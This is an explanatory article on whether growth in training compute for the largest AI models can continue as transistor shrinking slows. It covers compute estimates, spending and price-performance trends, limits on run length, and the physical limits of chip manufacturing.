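# Can the growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs continue as transistors stop shrinking?

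## Training compute and what it is made of

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more of it have been more capable, fairly predictably, and outsiders can estimate it more easily than most other aspects of how a company builds its AI. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a running set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The number of transistors on a chip grows far more slowly. It doubles about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, which is equivalent to growing about 1.4-fold a year. Over six years, these rates would multiply training compute by more than 15,000 and the number of transistors on a chip by 8.

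Developers have filled most of that gap by spending more money, buying or renting many more chips than they used to. How long they can keep doing this depends on several similar-sounding quantities that behave differently.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures speed, the number of FLOP done each second. People often confuse the two. Some older papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or a little under 10^20 FLOP.

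Strictly, training compute covers only the final run that produced the model, not the earlier experiments and failed attempts or the computing later used to answer users. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis whose methods later counts largely follow, preferred this measure to the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre because compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The choice makes a large difference, since the largest company-owned machines of 2019 to 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

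To estimate the compute of a run from its hardware, one multiplies four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' advertised peak performance that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips, and because the work rarely divides evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation for large runs typically at 30 to 50%. The individual cases in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* range more widely, from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

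The H100, an AI chip from the dominant maker, Nvidia, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Running 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation gives about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a realistic size for a training run, since the largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took roughly a billionth as much compute as Grok 4 and was trained on two graphics cards in under a week.

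When a developer publishes a model's design, researchers can also estimate its training compute from the design instead of the hardware. Each connection in a neural network uses about two FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) every time a training example passes through it. Working out how to correct the network afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six FLOP per connection per example. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute both ways and got 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP from the hardware and 4.7 × 10^17 from the design.

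Most modern estimates are rougher than that because companies publish less. Even the best estimates in Epoch AI's database could be off by a factor of three either way, and the one for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports about the hardware, has a margin of about thirtyfold. When compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth, which makes it hard to rank two models but matters little for a trend over a decade.

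Computing speed also depends on the number format. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. The 10^15 in the example is the H100's 16-bit peak. It matches the figures that Pilz and colleagues give for Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, whose 200,000 chips had a combined peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The H100's 8-bit peak is about twice as high, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses that figure to define the H100-equivalent, a unit for adding up different kinds of chip. A chip with double the H100's 8-bit peak counts as two. Converting H100-equivalents into training compute without knowing which format the run used can give an answer that is off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's tallies of training compute count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so a switch to shorter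 numbers shows up as growth.

Two of the four factors, utilisation and run length, have limited room to grow. A run at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better utilisation. Extending a 100-day run to a full year gives another factor of 3.65. Together, these gains would sustain fivefold annual growth for less than a year and a half. Any further growth has to come from more chips or faster ones.

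### Growth rates, and the part money plays

Growth figures are given as either yearly factors or doubling times. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Fivefold growth a year means doubling every 5.2 months. A doubling time of m months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/m).

OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months in the years after 2012, which is about 11.5× a year. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months produces growth of about 200,000-fold, compared with about 3,000-fold for 5.2 months. The same analysis found that from 1959 to 2012 training compute doubled about every two years, matching the pace of Moore's law, so there was no gap between the two to explain.

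Training compute is the product of its factors, so their growth rates multiply. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, which produced the 2.5× yearly growth in total performance that Pilz and colleagues measured.

The same rule applies to another way of splitting up the total:

training compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar

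"Money spent" on a training run can mean the full price of the chips or only the share used up during the run, since the chips can be used again. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts only that share of the hardware cost, plus electricity, and on that basis put GPT-4 at $40 million. Colossus had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion for its 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. At that price, the 100,000 chips in the example run would cost $3.5 billion. If they last four years, a 100-day run uses up about $240 million of that sum, before electricity, which works out to about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Someone must still pay the whole $3.5 billion at the start. Forecasts of when the money runs out can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which of the two sums they use.

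FLOP per dollar is price-performance (the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys) multiplied by utilisation and by the chip's working life in seconds. It therefore grows at the same rate as price-performance as long as utilisation and chip lifetimes hold roughly steady.

Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year and price-performance 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2×, close to the fivefold growth in compute, though the periods don't match exactly (the price-performance series starts only in 2023). Measured by logarithms, which add when growth factors multiply, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on these figures and better price-performance for about one quarter.

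### Transistors, heat and price

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors into a circuit that performs a simple logical step, and thousands into a circuit that adds or multiplies.

For decades, shrinking transistors made them cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit where one did before. A chip factory's costs depend largely on the area of silicon it processes, so each transistor gets cheaper. A smaller transistor also holds less electric charge, so switching it takes less time and energy.

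Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in terms of cost in a 1965 article for *Electronics*. The number of components per chip at which each component cost least had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of each component to fall to a tenth within five years. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore attributed much of the growth to denser circuits rather than larger chips, because the lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5. That year he also lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, the version people now quote.

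Moore's law is about how many transistors fit on a chip at an acceptable cost. A different rule, Dennard scaling, covers how much heat they give off. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) introduced this rule, which describes what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by some factor, such as 1.4, and lower the voltage by the same factor.

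- The area of each transistor halves, so twice as many fit.
- Each one draws 1.4 times less current at a voltage 1.4 times lower, and so uses half the power.
- Each one switches 1.4 times faster.

When a square millimetre of chip holds twice as many transistors and each uses half the power, it gives off the same heat as before. The transistors also switch faster, so the same area does about 2.8 times as much calculation for the same electricity.

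Dennard scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s. Designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because at low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Clock speeds, which had driven most of the improvement in ordinary processors for twenty years, levelled off. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) is right that without Dennard's rules a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt, but "necessary" is a bit strong as history, since transistor counts kept rising after the scaling ended, though more slowly than Moore had projected. Chipmakers coped by slowing the clock, switching off idle parts of the chip, and adopting designs with many arithmetic units working side by side. Those designs suit AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. How much further transistors can shrink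 is a separate question of physics and manufacturing.

Buyers care about performance per dollar, which can improve even when transistors don't. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought more computing from the same chip. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners for the chip, while an H100 buyer also pays Nvidia's large profit margin. Design also matters a lot. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, a performance gain that would take about fifteen years under Moore's law alone.

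The 49% yearly improvement is an average. Price-performance hardly changed from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Because there are only three years of data, the trend could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66% a year.

### What "sustained" can mean

People who ask whether compute growth can continue may mean any of three things. The table lists each with an illustrative rate from recent data.

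| Meaning of "sustained" | Growth per year | Doubling time | Total growth after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same growth rate | 5× | 5.2 months | about 3,100× |
| Slower exponential growth | 2.5× | 9 months | about 98× |
| A constant level of spending | 1.49× | 1.7 years | about 7× |

Holding the same growth rate is by far the most demanding case. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, spending on the largest run has to grow about 3.4× a year to make up the rest, or more than 400× over five years.

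The 2.5× in the second row is how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer can grow faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. But if its capacity grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year. Once that share reaches 100%, the developer can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* points out that capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take dramatic changes in the economy.

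If developers spend the same amount on each new run, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves. They could keep this up more or less indefinitely, and compute would still double every 1.7 years if price-performance kept improving at its recent rate. This case is also the most exposed to the end of transistor shrinking, because a fixed budget buys more compute only if chips keep getting better or cheaper.

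## How fast the largest training runs have grown, and why

Since 2018 several groups have measured how fast training compute is growing, and their estimates range from about 2× to more than 11× a year. Some of the spread reflects real differences in growth between years. Much of it comes from the choice of models and start dates, and a surprising amount comes from a few Go-playing programs.

### Why the published rates differ

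Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the first widely quoted measurement of this growth at OpenAI in 2018. They chose well-known models that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it, aiming for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Compute in their sample grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. OpenAI first gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, preserved that wording. The corrected post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), gives 3.4 months and two years. The correction barely changes the figure for AI, but it lowers the growth that Moore's law alone would have delivered over the same years from 12-fold to 7-fold.

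OpenAI's worked examples illustrate where the growth came from. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips for about five and a half days. In late 2016 Google ran a "neural architecture search", which trained 12,800 small networks to find the best design, using 800 chips for 28 days. The search used 400 times as many chips for five times as long, and each chip was 2.7 times faster, so it used about 5,000 times the compute, a doubling every four months. Until 2014 few researchers had the software to train on many chips at once. For a couple of years after that, adding chips brought diminishing returns, until new training methods and faster links between chips eased the problem. Going from two chips to 800 was cheap because the starting number was so low. The same 400-fold increase from the 200,000 chips of xAI's Colossus would require 80 million chips.

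The last point in OpenAI's series, AlphaGo Zero, is much less certain. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet puts it at about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's database has more recently listed it at 6.5 × 10^20, some 200 times lower. The likely reason is that only the higher figure includes the millions of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn. Producing those games took hundreds of times more computing than adjusting the network did. Without the games, compute grew only about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling about every six months. The architecture search doesn't have this problem, so growth up to 2016 does seem to have been about as fast as OpenAI thought.

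Jaime Sevilla and colleagues repeated OpenAI's analysis in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They found that training compute across their 93 models doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to early 2022. For the period OpenAI studied, they found a doubling every 3.7 months, nearly the same as OpenAI's result, so differences in method can't explain much of the gap between the two studies' headline figures. Their three eras are the decades before deep learning, the deep-learning era, and a "large-scale era" that began around late 2015, when a few organisations with far more money started training much bigger models than everyone else.

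Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to the 19 models in the large-scale group and found a doubling time of 10.7 months, or about 2.2× a year. With so few models, the interval ran from 8 to 27 months. The Go programs distort this line too. In the 2022 data, AlphaGo Master, a version from early 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master and held the record for almost four years. The two programs made growth in the large-scale series look slower because they came near its start, whereas they made growth in OpenAI's series look faster because they came at its end. Compute rose almost 70-fold between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, while a 10.7-month doubling time would have given about a ninefold increase.

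The current growth estimates all draw on Epoch AI's database. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that a model counts as "notable" there if, for example, it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations or cost more than a million dollars to train. For 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's headline figure for growth in training compute is 4.4× a year, while its regression gives 4.7×, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. Our World in Data, using newer data, puts growth at roughly 4.3× a year. For language models that were among the five largest at release, Epoch AI estimates 5× a year since 2020, with an interval of 4× to 6×. Since the intervals overlap, it isn't clear that training compute has grown faster for these models than for notable models in general.

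| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known models, large for their time | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| 93 models of all sizes | 2012–early 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| 19 large-scale models | late 2015–early 2022 | 2.2× | 10.7 months |
| 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.4× to 4.7× | 5.4 to 5.6 months |
| Language models in the top five at release | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

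Excluding the early burst and the slow trend that broke down, every estimate of growth falls between 4.3× and 5× a year. After ten years, growth at the higher rate would give about 4.5 times as much compute as growth at the lower rate. Compute varies much more between individual models. xAI's Grok 4 used about 900 times as much as OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, though the two came out within a month of each other in the summer of 2025.

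### Has the growth slowed since early 2025?

An average over six years can hide a recent change, so the table lists some of the individual models that were the largest in Epoch AI's database when they came out.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
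| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 |

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken it, according to newer data charted by Our World in Data, but with less than twice the compute. The record for training compute grew about 4.4× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 3, then about 1.9× a year from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra. If it had kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, more than three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

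The apparent sharp slowdown depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, the one for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Our World in Data gives a margin of error of tenfold in either direction for estimates based on leaks or the size of a data centre, and about thirtyfold for speculative ones. A tenfold margin would put GPT-6 Astra between about 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, a range that includes both no growth since Grok 3 and growth well above the old trend. There may also be larger runs that outsiders have been unable to estimate. About half of all notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

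None of the seven largest models with a compute figure comes from Anthropic, which had disclosed very little until early December 2026. Then its chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The 10^26 figure covers all stages of training, according to a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

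The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. He works from a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which would still be less than Grok 4 used in 2025. Outsiders had probably been overestimating Anthropic's training compute. Nesov now thinks the Opus 4 series took about half as much chip capacity as he had assumed, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also extrapolated that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but most of Anthropic's 2026 releases won't be among them.

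Some leading developers have been building better models without much larger training runs. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to greater gains from post-training. During pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and during post-training it learns to follow instructions, solve problems and behave well. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems step by step, which made extra post-training worthwhile.

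In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from one benchmark to another. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 could have produced something better still, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken experiments, training data and months that OpenAI didn't have, with Anthropic ahead of it at coding. OpenAI's overall development compute probably still grew, since its spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

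Epoch AI expected the detour to be short. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and once it made up a large part of the total, increasing it further would cost as much as increasing everything. GPT-6 would therefore probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. By current estimates, GPT-6 Astra did use more, about 4.5 times as much. But that is growth of only about 2.6× a year, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before.

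For a while, very large runs also seemed unlikely to be worth the investment. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the AI publication Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspected that xAI's competitors had better training methods. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the big companies were using a lot of their compute for experiments to find the best training methods.

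They had plenty of compute to experiment with. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This is probably the best-supported estimate of its kind, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computers for each year: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. About half of the 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. xAI had trained the largest known model, but it probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100-equivalents.

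At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 could have done the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP of GPT-6 Astra in about 16 days. Half of that capacity could have done about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, close to the fivefold trend, but that would have put roughly all of OpenAI's research compute into a single run. OpenAI seems to have preferred to divide its chips among more projects. Fivefold growth is a fair description of 2020 to early 2025, but the largest runs have probably grown more slowly since then, more by choice than for lack of chips.

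### More chips, faster chips and more money

Epoch AI's current figures show costs rising 3.5× a year and imply that spending supplied about three-quarters of the growth in training compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* had earlier estimated that costs grew 2.4× a year. Training compute for the largest models grew about 4.2× a year between 2018 and 2024, so the earlier estimate implies that spending supplied about 60% of the growth.

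Data on the machines themselves provide another check. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, including only systems that, when they started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. They fitted their trends to the 57 systems that had ranked in the world's top ten. The table shows those trends alongside Colossus and Summit, the latter a US government supercomputer that led in 2019.

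| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, 2025 | Growth per year among leading machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | about $200 million | about $7 billion | 1.9× |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 2.0× |
| 16-bit performance | – | over 50 times Summit's | 2.5× |

Chip numbers and chip speed grew at the same rate, but better technology supplied less than half of the growth because the faster chips also cost more. Hardware cost rose 1.9× a year while the number of chips rose only 1.6×, so the cost per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, rose by almost 20% a year. Total performance grew 2.5× a year, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year. By this measure, spending supplied about 70% of the growth in performance, which is between the two estimates from training costs.

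The computing power of the leading machines grew 2.5× a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew 4.2×. Companies' faster-growing machines, shorter number formats and longer runs explain most of the gap. Companies run nearly all the big training runs, and the computing power of their machines grew 2.7× a year, against 1.9× for those of governments and universities. Measuring each chip's speed in its fastest number format, to account for the move to shorter numbers, raises the companies' rate to about 3.0×. The length of training runs also grew about 1.4× a year, and multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2.

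Pilz and colleagues also calculated that the computing speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4× a year. That is slightly faster than the speed of the largest machines grew, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, the runs would take about 18 years to catch up with the largest machines, which had ten times the speed the runs needed.

The dataset behind these figures covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. The cost estimates are accurate to within about a factor of three. An error that affects every year equally would not change the growth rates, but if a company became more secretive as its machines grew, growth would look slower than it was.

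### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Run length, which has grown 1.4× a year, is closer to its limit than the other sources of growth. Epoch AI estimated that rate (interval 1.3× to 1.5×) from 38 language models released since 2020, all among the five largest at release. In the same analysis, it attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which seems high. On a logarithmic scale, 1.4× is about a quarter of 4.2× annual growth and a fifth of 5× growth. A third would fit only if runs had been lengthening faster before 2020.

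A longer run costs more, but the length of a run is limited more by what the developer gives up by starting early. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. Starting a month earlier gives it another month of training but commits the whole run to chips and methods that are a month older. Beyond some length, the loss from older technology outweighs the gain from more time.

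The best length follows from a short calculation. Let T be the length of the run in years and g the yearly rate at which chips and methods improve together, as a natural logarithm. Relative to a fixed finishing date, the effective compute of the run (the raw amount, adjusted for the quality of the chips and methods) is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year and that price-performance improves 1.35× a year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in both rates gives an interval of 6 to 14 months. If runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029.

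This is a soft limit. By the same formula, a one-year run has only about 6% less effective compute than a run of the best length, though a two-year run has less than half as much. The formula also implies that most of the benefit of lengthening a run comes early. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies its raw FLOP by 2.6 but its effective compute by only 1.4.

How quickly training methods improve is the most important input and the least certain. If methods improve twofold a year, the best length for a training run is about a year, and if they improve sixfold, it is under six months. Anthropic's small runs of 2026 suggest that methods may have been improving quickly, which would bring the limit on run length closer.

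The calculation also assumes that a company can add new chips during a run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort. If it couldn't, a company with a growing budget would have another reason to wait, because it could start later with a bigger machine. With hardware budgets growing 1.9× a year, as in the supercomputer data, the best length for a run would then fall to about six months.

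Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in their computing power drops from 5× to about 3.6× a year if nothing else changes. Over five years, computing power would grow about 580-fold instead of 3,100-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, by building data centres more quickly or spreading a run over several. To keep the old pace, the number of chips in the leading machines would have to grow about 2.2× a year instead of 1.6×.

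## How much smaller transistors can get

A developer who can't add chips fast enough may still get more computing power from better ones. For most of the history of computing, making chips better meant making transistors smaller. Transistors are still shrinking, but much more slowly than the names of the latest manufacturing processes suggest, and most of the improvement in AI chips now comes from other changes.

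### What goes wrong when a transistor shrinks

Modern chips use field-effect transistors, in which current flows between two contacts through a strip of silicon called the channel. A very thin insulator separates the channel from a metal electrode called the gate. The electric field from a voltage on the gate passes through the insulator and pulls charge into the channel, which then conducts.

This works only if the gate has much more influence over the channel than the two contacts have. In a shorter channel the contacts have more influence, and current leaks through even when the switch is off. Engineers have responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. According to the essay *Moore's Law, past and future*, the gate sat on top of a flat channel until about 2012. Chipmakers then adopted the finFET, which turns the channel on its edge, like a fin, so that the gate covers three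 sides. The newest chips use a gate-all-around, or nanosheet, design, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely.

Wrapping the gate does little to reduce tunnelling. An electron has some chance of appearing on the far side of a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross, and the chance rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. Electrons can tunnel through the insulator into the gate, or along a very short channel from one contact to the other. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 forecast by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, collects published estimates of the limits. The insulator must be at least 1.3 nanometres thick according to an estimate from 2000, which allows 0.7 for a perfect barrier and 0.6 for the roughness of real surfaces. Chipmakers have since eased that problem with new insulating materials that work as well when thicker. The shortest workable silicon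 gate is about 3 nanometres long, or roughly six repeating units of the silicon crystal, according to an estimate from 2010.

Heat can also switch a transistor on or off. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and if that energy falls close to the energy of random molecular motion, they will switch by themselves. *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 magazine article by Constantin, cites an estimate that this happens at gate lengths of 4 to 5 nanometres, which the industry might reach by 2030. Other materials would allow smaller gates. A team at Tsinghua University reported a transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate, made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but making one in a laboratory is much easier than making 100 billion on a chip.

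Then there is the printing. Chipmakers project the pattern of a circuit onto silicon with light, and the finest spacing they can print in one pass is about

0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 20 nanometres between neighbouring lines. Newer "high-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 and a limit of about 12. A factory can get below the limit by printing a layer in several passes, but that costs more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, did this for its first 3-nanometre process. According to James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, it went back to single passes for some layers of a cheaper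 version, N3E, and gave up some density in return.

Small features also receive few photons. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of the older ultraviolet light, so the same dose contains fewer of them. If a spot receives 10,000 photons on average, the number varies by about 1% from spot to spot, but if it receives 100, the number varies by about 10%. This variation leaves some lines too thin or broken. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, a fault rate of one in a billion leaves 100 faulty transistors.

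On-chip memory has shrunk less than logic. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that typically uses six transistors per bit. A TSMC memory cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in both the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations, and 0.0175 in the 2-nanometre generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. The design tricks that let TSMC pack logic more tightly at 3 nanometres didn't work for SRAM. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reported that the next full generation, due in 2028, should fit 48 megabits into a square millimetre, 1.28 times as many as now. If that happens, SRAM density will have risen about 1.5-fold between 2020 and 2028, compared with the 16-fold rise Moore's law would predict.

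### What the node names measure

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and its name once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the end of this match to the 28- and 22-nanometre generations. Since then the number has not matched any length on the chip, and different companies' "2-nanometre" processes can have different dimensions.

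TSMC's N3E is a manufacturing process of the 3-nanometre generation. Its gates are 48 nanometres apart and its finest wires are 23 nanometres apart, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*. *Moore's Law, past and future* recommends multiplying these two spacings to estimate the smallest area that a transistor can occupy. For N3E this comes to about 1,100 square nanometres, the area of a square with sides of 33 nanometres. That is more than 100 times the area of a square with sides of 3 nanometres.

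Engineers arrange logic in rows of standard cells, so the height of a cell and the spacing between gates determine how dense the logic can be. The table compares TSMC's 7-nanometre process with two future generations on the roadmap of imec, a Belgian research institute that works with all the big chipmakers. The TSMC dimensions come from Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, and the imec figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). The "A" in imec's names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.

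| Generation | Expected or introduced | Gate spacing | Cell height | Product | Shrinkage since 7 nm | Shrinkage implied by the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 13,680 nm² | – | – |
| A14 (1.4 nm) | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 2.6× | 25× |
| A10 (1 nm) | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 3.3× | 49× |

A 3.3-fold shrinkage over twelve or thirteen years means density doubles about every seven years. The levelling off is clear only from about 2020. Density measured by the method in *Moore's Law, past and future* doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. Growth then slowed a little, but the finFET sustained it for another decade or so.

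### A forecast of when GPUs stop improving

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to work out what the end of shrinking would do to graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI training runs. They took data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and narrowed 21 candidate features down to two that predicted performance well and had a plausible causal link to it. One was process size, the number in the node name. The other was the number of cores, the small processors that work side by side on a GPU. Their fitted formula is

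log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

The formula gives 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip with 6,912 cores on a 7-nanometre process, compared with a real figure of 1.95 × 10^13. Across the dataset, it explains 95% of the variation in performance (on a logarithmic scale).

Both inputs, the number of cores and process size, were then projected forward. The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years, while process size had halved every 4.8 years. If these trends continue, extra cores supply about four-fifths of the yearly growth in performance and smaller process size the other fifth. The number of cores alone explains 93.6% of the variation. Shrinking matters in the model mainly because more cores need more transistors.

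They then added two limits. The first is that process size stops falling somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with a median of 1.5. They treated 0.7 as a hard floor because in 2020 researchers had made a prototype transistor with a fin about that thick, not much more than the width of a silicon atom. The second is a minimum number of transistors per core, because designers can still add cores after shrinking stops by using fewer transistors for each one. The lowest number in the data for any GPU was 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs that researchers had used for AI had at least 2.4 million.

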